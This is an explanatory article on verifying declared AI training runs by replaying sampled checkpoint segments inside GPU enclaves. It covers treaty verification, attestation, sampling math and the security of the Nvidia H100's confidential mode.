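# Replaying AI training inside GPU confidential computing enclaves

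## Why an inspector would replay training without seeing it

Training replay is a proposed method for checking how a developer trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model. An inspector re-runs part of a past training run and compares the outcome with what the developer declared. (It is unrelated to a "replay attack", in which an intruder records a valid message and sends it again.) Developers closely guard the materials needed for a re-run, so one proposal is to re-run the training inside a hardware enclave, a part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can neither read nor change. Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) many developers use for training, has offered an enclave mode since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 chip.

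The idea of checking large training runs this way owes much to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which considers governments overseeing companies within their borders and states checking each other's compliance with a treaty. In both cases the paper assumes a developer who would gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it expects the breach to stay hidden. The rules could cap the computation used to train a model, forbid certain data (such as code for cyberattacks), limit the share of training done by reinforcement learning, or set a ceiling on test scores.

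Some agreements could do without replay. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, writes that checks that chips only run existing models could support a general pause on training. Lui calls checks that training stays within agreed limits arguably more demanding technically, but they would let some training continue. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, writes that with today's tools a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification would let them reopen.

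As of December 2026, no treaty or government programme appears to require replay. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September have no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies even to report safety incidents.

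### What a training run consists of

A neural network is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step the GPUs take a batch of examples from the training data, run them through the network and measure how wrong the output was. They then work out, for every weight, which way a small change would reduce the error. That set of directions is the gradient. The simplest update rule is

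W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t), D(t))

Here W(t) is the weights after t steps, D(t) is the batch, L is the measure of error, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Most large runs use a more elaborate rule, such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. These averages form the optimizer state, which is needed to repeat a step correctly.

A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state at one moment. Each checkpoint may take up terabytes. The training between two successive checkpoints is called a segment. Shavit calls the full record of a run its training transcript. It consists of the settings (including the random number seed), the data in the order the chips processed it, and the checkpoints. The record should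 also include the training code.

Replay works because a checkpoint, the next batches in order and the training settings almost completely determine the next checkpoint, so the developer has little freedom over the result. Hardware noise makes two repetitions of the same run drift slightly apart, and an inspector has to either allow for the drift or remove its causes.

### Why re-running a segment is stronger evidence than a declaration

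A developer might declare that it trained a model with a permitted amount of computation and no forbidden data. An inspector outside the data centre has little evidence to check this against, and a false declaration takes about as much effort to make as a true one. Shavit points out that training for a harmless purpose uses the same hardware as training for a criminal one, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

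Lying is much harder for the developer if the inspector can re-run a segment of training. If the developer used different batches between two checkpoints from the ones it declared, the gradients were different, and a re-run with the declared batches will end at different weights. A false transcript therefore has to contain checkpoints that lead from one to the next under the declared data and settings, and the last checkpoint has to match the actual model. Shavit thinks it plausible that finding such a transcript is very difficult, but this is a conjecture, and other researchers have already fooled an earlier checking scheme of the same type.

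The inspector does not have to repeat the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. A random sample of segments is enough, provided that the developer hands over a fixed record of the run before the inspector chooses the sample. If 5% of the segments are false, and a false segment always fails, then 60 random picks miss all of them with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. If only 1% are false, the inspector needs about 300 picks to get the same probability. These numbers barely depend on the length of the run, so in a run of 10,000 segments, 300 picks take 3% of the original computation. However, a random sample would probably miss a brief burst of training on forbidden data, which could occupy far less than 1% of a run.

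Replay also doesn't help detect a training run that the developer never declared. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof, since it is often easy to show that something exists and much harder to show that it doesn't. To catch undeclared runs, Shavit would supplement replay with logs that the chips keep of their own activity and a registry of who owns which chips.

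### Transparency against secrecy

A replay needs the training data, code and weights, which are what a developer is least willing to hand over. An inspector who has the weights has the model, and the data and code contain much of what the developer knows about building the next one. Shavit treats the developer's refusal to disclose them as a design constraint and warns, citing the history of arms control, that the most stringent verification measures may make states less likely to comply.

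The history of arms control has many cases of conflict between inspection and secrecy. In early 1963, the differences between Washington and Moscow over a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests came down to how many on-site inspections a year each side would accept (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have had to collect information on civilian biotechnology firms, possibly including trade secrets.

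Inspection is riskier for the owner of an AI model than for the owner of a missile. An inspector who can read a checkpoint can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original, whereas seeing a missile reveals only some information about it.

Harack and colleagues argue that the severity of the conflict depends on how much a check reveals beyond the point at issue, and that a mechanism that showed only compliance might face no conflict at all. A replay could come close to that, because it only needs to report whether a training segment reproduced. But some machine has to hold all the secrets while it works out the answer. Shavit proposed using a cluster of chips that both parties trust, and an enclave could potentially replace that cluster. Purely cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust any machine, but in 2023 Shavit ruled them out for large runs because they were too inefficient.

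### Enclaves, confidential VMs and attestation

Engineers have long known how to encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a processor ordinarily needs data in readable form to use it. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, protects data during use by having the hardware isolate a computation from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's tools. Many phones check fingerprints this way. The phone keeps the stored fingerprint in a protected area, and an app that requests a check receives only a yes or no.

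A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software, and cloud companies run many of them on one physical server. Normally the company's management software, the hypervisor, can read each VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the central processor (CPU) encrypts that memory so that the host, whoever physically holds and operates the server, cannot read it. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. A Hopper or Blackwell GPU in confidential mode needs a CPU with this feature and joins the enclave that CPU has set up (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A hospital could rent a confidential VM to analyse patient records without letting the cloud company's staff read them.

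Attestation lets someone at a distance check whether the protection is in place. The hardware produces a signed report of which chip, firmware and software are running, and the reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Some banking apps rely on a similar check, in which the phone supplies a signed statement that its operating system is unmodified and the bank's server rejects phones that cannot supply one. The reader has to trust the manufacturer, which is a lot to ask between rival states. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip after it is made without destroying it.

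### Two promises to two parties

An enclave used for replay must provide both confidentiality and integrity. It must keep the developer's weights, data and code hidden from the inspector, releasing only the agreed result. It must also assure the inspector that this result came from the agreed program, running on genuine hardware without interference from the developer.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's goals include stopping the host from reading or altering the code and data in the virtual machine. Nvidia designed the product for a cloud customer who wants both protections against the host. But in a replay, one party wants the code and data kept secret and another wants them unaltered. These parties distrust each other, and one of them may be the host.

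Hardware isolation alone neither protects the developer's weights nor assures the inspector that the result is correct. An enclave will run a program that copies the weights into its output, so the developer has to know what the checking program does before giving it access to a checkpoint. The inspector has to know that the program isn't rigged to report a match whatever the numbers are. Both therefore need to read the checking program, and the attestation report has to show that this same program ran. The inputs need checking too, because an enclave can compute correctly on a checkpoint that has nothing to do with the real run. The usual remedy is a commitment, in which the developer hands over a short digital fingerprint of each file early on and the enclave later confirms that the files match.

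A leak is permanent because nobody can recall copied weights. A false pass does its damage more slowly, and the inspector may still catch it by repeating the check on other machines, if the agreement allows it and the developer still has the records.

### Who holds the machines

Who the host is largely determines how much each promise depends on the enclave, because an enclave is weakest against its host. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential mode should withstand software attacks and "basic" physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the wiring between chips, but they place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Shavit reports a general understanding among hardware security specialists that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. Later attacks through server memory, such as TEE.fail, confirmed this.

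| Host of the replay | Promise that rests on the enclave | Result of a physical break |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Confidentiality for the developer | The inspector obtains the weights, data and code |
| Developer | Integrity for the inspector | A false result passes as genuine |
| Third party | Both | The third party, or whoever has corrupted it, can steal the secrets or falsify the result |

If the inspector holds the machines, integrity is easier to protect than secrecy, because the developer has no physical access to the chips and can tamper only through the files and code it supplies. But the developer's most valuable property is then in the inspector's building, protected only by the chip's defences. If the developer hosts the machines, its secrets never leave its premises, but the inspector has to trust a report from a machine the developer could have opened up beforehand.

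According to Shavit, the inspector has some protection in that second case. Most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that a later examination would very likely find, particularly if the chip is in tamper-evident packaging, so physical inspection could back up the attestation report. Inspection does little for a developer whose weights an inspector has already copied.

If a third party hosts the machines, neither side has them to itself, but both depend on the host's honesty and its guards. To reduce that dependence, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure together. Each party would inspect the hardware, and continuous monitoring would follow. Harack and colleagues list a realistic roadmap to such a data centre as research still to be done.

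## The 2023 trusted-cluster proposal, and an enclave in the cluster's place

In Shavit's design, the re-run on a trusted cluster is the last step. The process starts with a record that the training chips make themselves, because a developer that writes its own transcripts could leave out a run that broke the rules.

### From a chip's memory to a pass or fail

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split the weights into shards, and each chip holds and updates one. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware (the built-in software that runs beneath the developer's programs) should occasionally interrupt the work and copy the shard to storage the developer controls. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a digital fingerprint that nobody knows a practical way to reproduce with a different file. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware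 can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts. The inspector can later ask for the shard behind any hash, and only the real shard will match.

The snapshots have to come at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. They can be rare, since a large run occupies many chips for a long time and the inspector needs only one incriminating snapshot. Shavit's worked example assumes one per chip every ten days. One practical difficulty is that different programs keep the weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to locate them. Another is that Shavit knows of no simple way to tell a training job from other work on the same chips, such as a climate simulation. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt.

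The inspector can learn very little from a snapshot alone, because it is one slice of a model of unknown size. The developer has to account for it by pointing to the training transcript that produced it. So the developer periodically reports the snapshot hashes together with hashes of everything in the matching transcripts. The inspector, who has none of the files behind these hashes, uses the list to choose which segments to re-run, and also picks some chips to examine physically.

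The re-run takes place on a cluster with no connection to the outside world and no lasting storage. A third party runs the cluster, or both sides jointly oversee it. The cluster checks the developer's files against hashes supplied by the inspector. It then loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, repeats the training steps with the declared batches and settings, and compares the relevant slice of the result with the shard that the chip logged. The two count as equal if the distance between them is below a small number ε, which allows for hardware noise. The cluster outputs "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation. Once the transcript has passed, the same cluster can run other agreed programs on it, for example to score the final model on a benchmark or to search a random sample of the data for forbidden material.

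A pass shows that the declared inputs lead to the declared result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this property faithfulness and distinguishes it from uniqueness, meaning that nobody could feasibly produce a passing declaration without doing the declared training. Re-running tests only faithfulness. A developer could, for instance, report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, which the inspector can check.

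Shavit also suggests that the developer hand over hashes of the settings and training batches before training starts. The developer cannot yet know which weights the run will pass through or when a chip will take a snapshot, so it cannot tailor a false record to them. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where much of the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it. This is a large gap because developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning.

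### What it would cost, and how ready it is

Shavit lists three sources of ongoing overhead: the time lost when chips pause to save checkpoints and snapshots, the storage for transcripts until the inspector has examined them, and the computation for the re-runs. All three probably grow in proportion to the developer's total computation. Shavit doesn't estimate their sum, but says developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one. Building the trusted clusters is a separate, upfront cost, and each type of training chip may need its own cluster to avoid compatibility problems.

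Physical inspection also requires staff. Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. This assumes a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, the work would take about 232 people. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

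In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the parts of such a scheme separately and describe their ratings as rough. They call the re-run "partial re-running" and place it in a "mutually trusted data center", meaning one that all parties believe is very unlikely to leak what it processes.

| Part of the scheme | Feasibility | Development time |
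|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Provably random starting weights | High | Under 1 year |
| Weight snapshots logged by the chip | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Partial re-running | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Medium | 1–6 years |

The data centre could take the longest to be ready because it may need new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart call the requirement for mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", but they also describe a low-tech version that depends more on political will than on research. That version would limit how much information can leave the building, and its staff would live on site with little outside contact.

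They also point out a loophole that replay doesn't close. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer could declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Replay could confirm that the declared run happened, but nobody could easily tell whether the extra operations were this normal repetition or something illicit.

Scher and Thiergart discuss Nvidia's confidential mode as a way for countries to evaluate each other's finished models. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

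### The same protocol inside an enclave

An enclave could replace the trusted cluster if the chip's own protections could substitute for the air gap and the joint guards. It would have to protect only the re-run, whereas some proposals would put the original training in enclaves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one such scheme, in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of all the software and data loaded for training, and an auditor checks the logs against the signatures. That requires the protection to be on for the whole run, on every machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using confidential computing only for occasional tests on a small fraction of the hardware and leaving it off in regular operation, and a replay would suit that arrangement.

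Nobody seems to have published a full specification of a replay in GPU enclaves, but the pieces are mostly standard. They would fit together roughly like this:

1. The developer commits to its record. As the run proceeds, it hashes every checkpoint, batch, setting and piece of code, and gives the hashes to the inspector. This stops the developer from rewriting the record later, but it could still commit to a false record from the start. Only evidence outside its control, such as Shavit's chip snapshots, ties the record to the real run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the cluster's network traffic instead. The inspector could cheat as well, by hashing guesses at the contents of a small file, such as the learning rate, until one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing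 it.

2. The inspector draws segments at random. A developer that knew the draw in advance would cheat only in the other segments, so the draw comes after the commitment. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, add that checks made during training can give the inspector's habits away. A developer that sees when the enclave is in use can shift its cheating to the parts that the inspector seldom checks. They recommend waiting until the run is over where possible.

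3. The host boots the agreed replay image, which contains the operating system, the GPU drivers and the checking program. The host could alter the image, for example by adding a line that copies the weights to disk. Nothing prevents this, but the hardware measures what it boots, so the next step would expose the change. Both sides have read the source code beforehand and built the image themselves, so each knows what measurement to expect.

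4. Both sides check the attestation reports from the CPU and the GPU. The host could try to pass off an old report as a current one, so each side first sends a fresh random number that the new report has to include. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the rest of the check for a Hopper GPU, which covers Nvidia's certificates, whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and reference values for the driver and firmware. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, an enclave also disables debugging features such as breakpoints, which the host could otherwise use to watch or alter the program.

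5. The developer releases the decryption keys. Until now its files have been on the host's disks in encrypted form. The developer sends the keys through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, so the host cannot read them on the way. If a developer knows that a drawn segment is false, it could withhold the keys. Shavit would treat any refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

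6. The enclave loads the checkpoint and the batches, and hashes them. If the developer has sent cleaner files than the ones it committed to, the hashes won't match. A host that wanted an honest developer to fail could damage the files on their way in. The checking program should therefore report a bad hash separately from a failed re-run, so that the developer can send the file again.

7. The enclave runs the segment. The host could try to read or disturb the computation through the hardware, and only the chip's own defences stand in its way. The developer could cheat through the training code.

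8. The enclave compares the result with the committed checkpoint. The developer could try to hide a small change within the tolerance ε. *OVIG* (2026) warns that checks of the distance between end points can be open to this, especially when the segments are long. Short segments help, and a bit-exact comparison leaves no tolerance to exploit.

9. The enclave releases a verdict and nothing else. The inspector would like to learn more, and even the timing or length of a message can carry information. The checking program therefore sends a message of fixed length at a fixed time. It signs the message with a key that appears in the attestation report, so that the host cannot forge a verdict. Three hundred yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 300 bits, and a one-terabyte checkpoint contains eight trillion.

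The training code in step 7 is the most awkward part. The inspector can read the checking program, but the developer's training code is one of the secrets the enclave protects. A dishonest developer could write code that ignored the declared batches and trained on other examples hidden in the code. The replay would then reproduce the false record exactly. The checking program can limit the size of the code and deny it access to the final checkpoint, but a few megabytes of code can still hide a few megabytes of text. A better solution would be for both sides to agree on a public training program and keep only its settings secret. But Shavit allows the settings to include snippets of code, and developers probably regard some of their code as too valuable to publish. Another program in the enclave would then have to inspect the secret code, and writing one that a determined developer couldn't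 fool seems hard.

An enclave also can't force the host to cooperate. The host can switch the machine off or claim it is broken, so the agreement would need to specify how many failed attempts are acceptable and where the parties would repeat the replay.

### How many segments to draw

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector draws n of them at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, and all n draws do so with a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

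P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, as in the earlier example, the chance of detection is about 95%. For other small values of f, a 95% chance takes about 3/f draws, so if one segment in a thousand is false, the inspector needs about 3,000.

The formula treats the draws as independent, so the inspector might pick the same segment twice. Avoiding repeats helps a little in a short run. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false, a random sample of 300 different segments will include at least one of them about 97% of the time.

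The formula also assumes that a false segment always fails its replay. If half of the false segments passed the comparison, f would in effect be halved, and 300 draws would catch the developer only about 78% of the time. A loose tolerance in step 8 therefore requires more replays.

A developer that understands the formula will confine its violation to as few segments as possible. If it needs only one false segment, the chance of detection equals the share of the run that the inspector replays, or 3% in the earlier example of a 10,000-segment run. Inspectors could respond by sampling suspicious segments more often. *ReplayAudit* (2026) examines a version of this for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), using sealed records of the model's error and the size of each update to help decide what to replay. The auditor in that work sees the model's state, and the paper leaves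 private verification as an extension.

### What researchers have demonstrated

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an end-to-end demonstration of training replay inside GPU enclaves. The closest work is AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues built for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The company commits to hashes during training, and the customer later picks random parts of the run. An attested enclave on the company's machines recomputes those parts and returns only the result of the check.

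AFTUNE's enclave runs on a CPU. Jin and colleagues chose a CPU because CPU enclaves are widely available, whereas GPU enclaves are still emerging and enclave support on other AI chips is uneven. The enclave in their tests had 16 GB of memory. The 14 billion weights of Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tested, take up 28 GB at the usual 16 bits each, not counting the optimizer state. They therefore divided the run into blocks by layer as well as by time, so one block might cover four neighbouring layers over eight training steps.

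To check such a block alone, the enclave needs its inputs and outputs, so the company has to record them during training. Depending on block size, this recording slowed training of the 14-billion-weight model by 11% to 28% and took 179 to 304 GB of storage per 2,048 training examples. In the middle setting, the recorded data came to about 1.5 GB per second of training, and the enclave took 78 seconds to verify one block. A GPU enclave with enough memory for the whole model could repeat complete segments from the checkpoints alone, so the company wouldn't have to record anything between layers.

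Even so, checking blocks was much more practical than training inside the CPU enclave. The full training job for a small image model took 211 seconds in the enclave and 7 seconds on an unprotected GPU.

Splitting the work by layers also lets the customer choose which blocks to check. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a company poisons 10% of the training examples for an 8-billion-weight model, checking a random 20% of blocks catches it only 36% of the time. A sample half as large, taken only from the blocks that read in the data, catches it 98% of the time.

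Checking training is easier in AFTUNE's setting than in a treaty inspection. The customer supplies the training data, so it can hash the data itself, and nobody has to hide the data from the checker. The company also publishes a hash of the original model before it has a contract with the customer, which gives every check a trusted starting point. A treaty inspector checking a run that started from random weights would have to rely on the seed, and would have only the developer's account of what the data was.

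*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also has a CPU enclave check the work of unprotected GPUs, but during training. The enclave keeps the trusted copy of the weights, secretly picks steps to recompute, and ends the run if the GPU's result differs too much from its own. Recomputing is much slower in the enclave than on the GPU, so the checks have to be infrequent. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick behavioural fingerprints of a model with occasional replay challenges. They report minimal overhead on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the models a treaty would cover.

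## One H100 in confidential mode

The H100 was the first GPU on the market with a confidential mode. Nvidia released the software for this mode in July 2023 for early testing and in February 2024 for general use. In the basic arrangement, the host assigns one H100 to one confidential VM. The CPU protects the VM's memory, and the GPU's hardware protects the data the VM sends it.

Nvidia's engineers adapted the H100's protected memory area from a feature for protecting films. Earlier Nvidia GPUs could set aside an area of memory for decoded films, and only the display hardware could move images out of it. The H100's protected area holds data for computation, and any data leaving it must be encrypted.

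### The protected region and its exits

Confidential mode is a setting stored on the GPU board. Changing it takes effect only after a reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory, so the host can't switch the protection off while a model is loaded. During start-up, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.

After the reset, most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region. A firewall on the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU and the GPU, stops the host from reading or writing this region. Inside it, the GPU's arithmetic units work on unencrypted data. Once they have accessed protected memory, the hardware blocks them from accessing anything outside it, so a training program can't write the weights to unprotected GPU memory. The program can still send the weights, encrypted, to the confidential VM, so the checking program in the VM has to control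 what leaves.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out which parts of the chip handle traffic across the boundary:

- The copy engines move bulk data such as weights and batches. They encrypt data on its way out, and decrypt and check it on its way in.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. It exchanges encrypted commands and replies with the driver, the software in the VM that operates the GPU.
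- SEC2 is a security processor that sets up the protected region, checks signed commands and wipes memory that programs have finished with. It can decrypt data but can't encrypt it.

When the driver starts, it sets up a shared secret with the GSP through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read the messages. The driver and the GPU then derive 44 keys from this secret: 32 for the copy engines, six for the GSP and six for SEC2. Traffic to the GPU and traffic from it use different keys. The host can't read the keys, and the hardware destroys them when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. The VM checks the GPU's attestation report before it lets any program use the GPU.

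### How the encryption works

The copy engines use AES-GCM, a standard cipher that both hides data and detects changes to it. The sender feeds a secret key K, a message number (the initialization vector, or IV) and a block counter i into the AES algorithm, which produces a string of random-looking bits. It then combines that string with the data:

C(i) = P(i) ⊕ AES(K, IV, i)

Here P(i) is a 16-byte block of the data and C(i) is its encrypted version. The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of the data wherever the string has a 1. The receiver has the same key, so it can produce the same string and flip the bits back.

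An IV must never repeat under the same key. If two messages P and P′ used the same string, an eavesdropper could XOR the encrypted messages to cancel out the string and obtain P ⊕ P′. For two successive checkpoints, this would show which bits of the weights had changed. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the IV is 96 bits long and increases with every message, and Nvidia's software replaces the key before the IVs run out.

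The rising IV also protects against a host that records a valid message and sends it again. The receiver keeps its own count, which has increased by then, so the decryption fails. The sender attaches a tag, calculated from the key and the encrypted message, so the receiver can detect altered data. If the host changes even one bit, the tag won't match and the transfer ends in an error. Encryption keeps a developer's data secret on the wires, and the tag lets the inspector confirm that the host hasn't swapped a batch between the VM and the GPU.

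In confidential mode, the H100 restricts the maintenance ports that could otherwise let the host read the chip despite the encryption. It disables JTAG, a port chip engineers use for debugging, and gives only basic information about the card's health to the motherboard's management controller, through which data-centre staff usually service GPUs. It also switches off the performance counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a separate setting, DevTools mode, which keeps the encryption on. The attestation report shows when DevTools mode is on, and the parties to a replay should refuse to continue if it is.

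### One batch, from the disk to the GPU and back

Suppose an H100 is replaying a segment and the next batch is 32,768 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). At 4 bytes per token, the batch takes up about 131 kilobytes. It would travel as follows:

1. The host reads the encrypted batch from its disk into memory that it shares with the VM.
2. The VM copies the batch into its private memory, decrypts it with the developer's key and checks its hash against the developer's commitment.
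3. Software in the VM encrypts the batch again, this time with a key that a copy engine also holds, and places it in a bounce buffer. The bounce buffer is necessary because the CPU doesn't let the GPU read the VM's private memory.
4. The copy engine fetches the batch over the PCIe bus, checks the tag and decrypts the batch into the protected region.
5. The VM sends the commands that start each calculation.
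6. The arithmetic units calculate the error, the gradient and the new weights. The weights and the optimizer state stay in the protected region, ready for the next batch.
7. A copy engine encrypts the few numbers that the VM needs after each step, such as the measured error, and places them in a bounce buffer, from which the VM collects and decrypts them. At the end of the segment, the final weights take the same route, and the VM compares them with the committed checkpoint.

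In step 3, the CPU has to do the encryption, which limits the link to about 4 GB per second, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). At that speed the batch crosses in about 33 microseconds. Checkpoints take much longer because they can be hundreds of thousands of times larger.

Nvidia intended existing programs to run unchanged, and most probably do. But training programs often load data from "pinned" memory, which a GPU can normally read directly. In confidential mode, Nvidia's software replaces those reads with slower encrypted transfers. The related function cudaHostRegister returns an error. According to Nvidia's release notes for the general version, at most 18 CUDA contexts are allowed at a time (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for GPU programs, and a context is roughly one program's session on the GPU). A developer whose original code relied on an unsupported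 function would have to change that code for the replay and convince the inspector that the change didn't affect the result.

The driver also has to stay loaded throughout. If it unloads, the session keys are lost, and the GPU won't set up new ones until it has reset and wiped its memory. The replay would then have to restart the segment.

### What an independent reconstruction found

Nvidia has published only high-level descriptions of confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the system from outside. They assigned one GPU to a confidential VM on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and tested two versions of Nvidia's driver.

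The kernel drivers are open source, so Gu and colleagues could add logging to see how the drivers start the GPU, derive keys and move data. The main CUDA software is closed, so they replaced an encryption library it uses with a modified copy and logged the calls. They couldn't observe the firmware inside the GPU, and pieced together its role from Nvidia's patents, a conference talk and the traffic they could intercept.

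One experiment tested the firewall with a program that acted as a hostile host. It read every position in the 16 MB window through which a host normally manages the GPU, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 1,042 (0.02%) returned a non-zero value, and the rest returned errors. Gu and colleagues couldn't tell what the 1,042 positions were for and called on Nvidia to explain them.

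They also identified six paths by which data travels between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Contents encrypted, but queue positions and message headers readable; the host can alter the queue pointers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small pieces of driver data | Contents encrypted, but timing gives away large transfers |
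| Memory faults | Error reports from the GPU | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when the GPU logs a fault |
| Unified memory | Instructions for moving data between CPU and GPU memory | Queue and completion signals of the set-up channel unprotected; its commands are signed |
| Memory scrubbing | Instructions to wipe freed memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
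| CUDA | Weights, batches, GPU code and launch settings | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The commands to the GSP were among the most exposed. The driver and the GSP exchange them through a queue in shared memory, along with a table that lists where each part of the queue is stored. The table's first entry is its own address, so a host can scan memory for a page that begins with its own location and use it to find the whole queue. The host can't read the commands, but Gu and colleagues write that the number of queue slots a long command takes up can reveal its type with high accuracy. The host could also change the pointers that mark the next command, which might make the GPU process commands out of order, repeat them or skip them.

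The timing leak is smaller. Over the lifetime of one VM, Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that watched the queue could tell the two groups apart.

The host can't alter the scrubbing commands, because SEC2 checks their signatures. But SEC2 can't encrypt, so its signal that a wipe has finished is unprotected, and the host could forge it. The driver might then treat memory as clean when it wasn't. A full GPU reset would still wipe everything before the host could use the GPU for something else.

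None of these experiments recovered any weights or training data. An inspector who hosted the replay could learn when the GPU performed certain operations and roughly how large some of them were, which might hint at model details the developer wants to keep secret. A dishonest developer hosting it could disturb the order of commands, but this seems unlikely to make a false segment pass, since it would most likely cause a crash or a failed comparison.

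The CUDA path matters most for replay because it carries the weights and batches. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA software collect its session keys and call encryption functions, which fits Nvidia's account, but they describe the rest of their explanation of how this path protects its data as "reasoned speculation". A developer who lets an inspector host the machines therefore relies largely on Nvidia's word that the weights and batches are protected.

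Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. They recommended encrypting both the queue information and the commands, and making the commands take constant or randomly varying times. They don't say how Nvidia replied. They noticed that newer drivers use separate keys for memory scrubbing, while older ones reused another key. One of the new keys has no apparent use yet, and they suspect Nvidia may intend it for encrypting the scrubbing commands.

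### The GPU's own memory is not encrypted

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so the weights, optimizer state and current batch are unencrypted there while a replay runs.

Nertney considers the H100's memory safe from common physical attack tools, such as interposers, because it is inside the same package as the processor. An interposer has to be inserted into a connection, which is possible with ordinary server memory because it comes on removable modules. To reach the H100's memory, an attacker would have to open the package and tap very fine wiring. Gu and colleagues call this technically challenging and say it has a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. Nvidia does not claim to protect against such an attack.

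This is reassuring for a hospital that rents a GPU from a cloud company, but less so for a developer whose replay takes place in a rival government's building. A state laboratory could afford to destroy many chips while practising, and it would need to succeed only once. The attacker would probably have to tap the memory while the chip was running, because this type of memory loses its contents without power. Guards or cameras from both sides could make that harder, but then the developer would be relying on them as well as the chip.

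### What confidential mode costs

Leaving the GPU's memory unencrypted also means that confidential mode can run with little slowdown. Nertney writes that the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth are the same with confidential mode on or off. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, so it depends on how much a program computes for each byte it moves.

In early tests, confidential mode slowed inference only slightly. In the benchmarks of *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B produced 6.85% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode, while the slowdown for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was close to zero. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues also found a modest slowdown, which shrank as they increased the batch size and input length.

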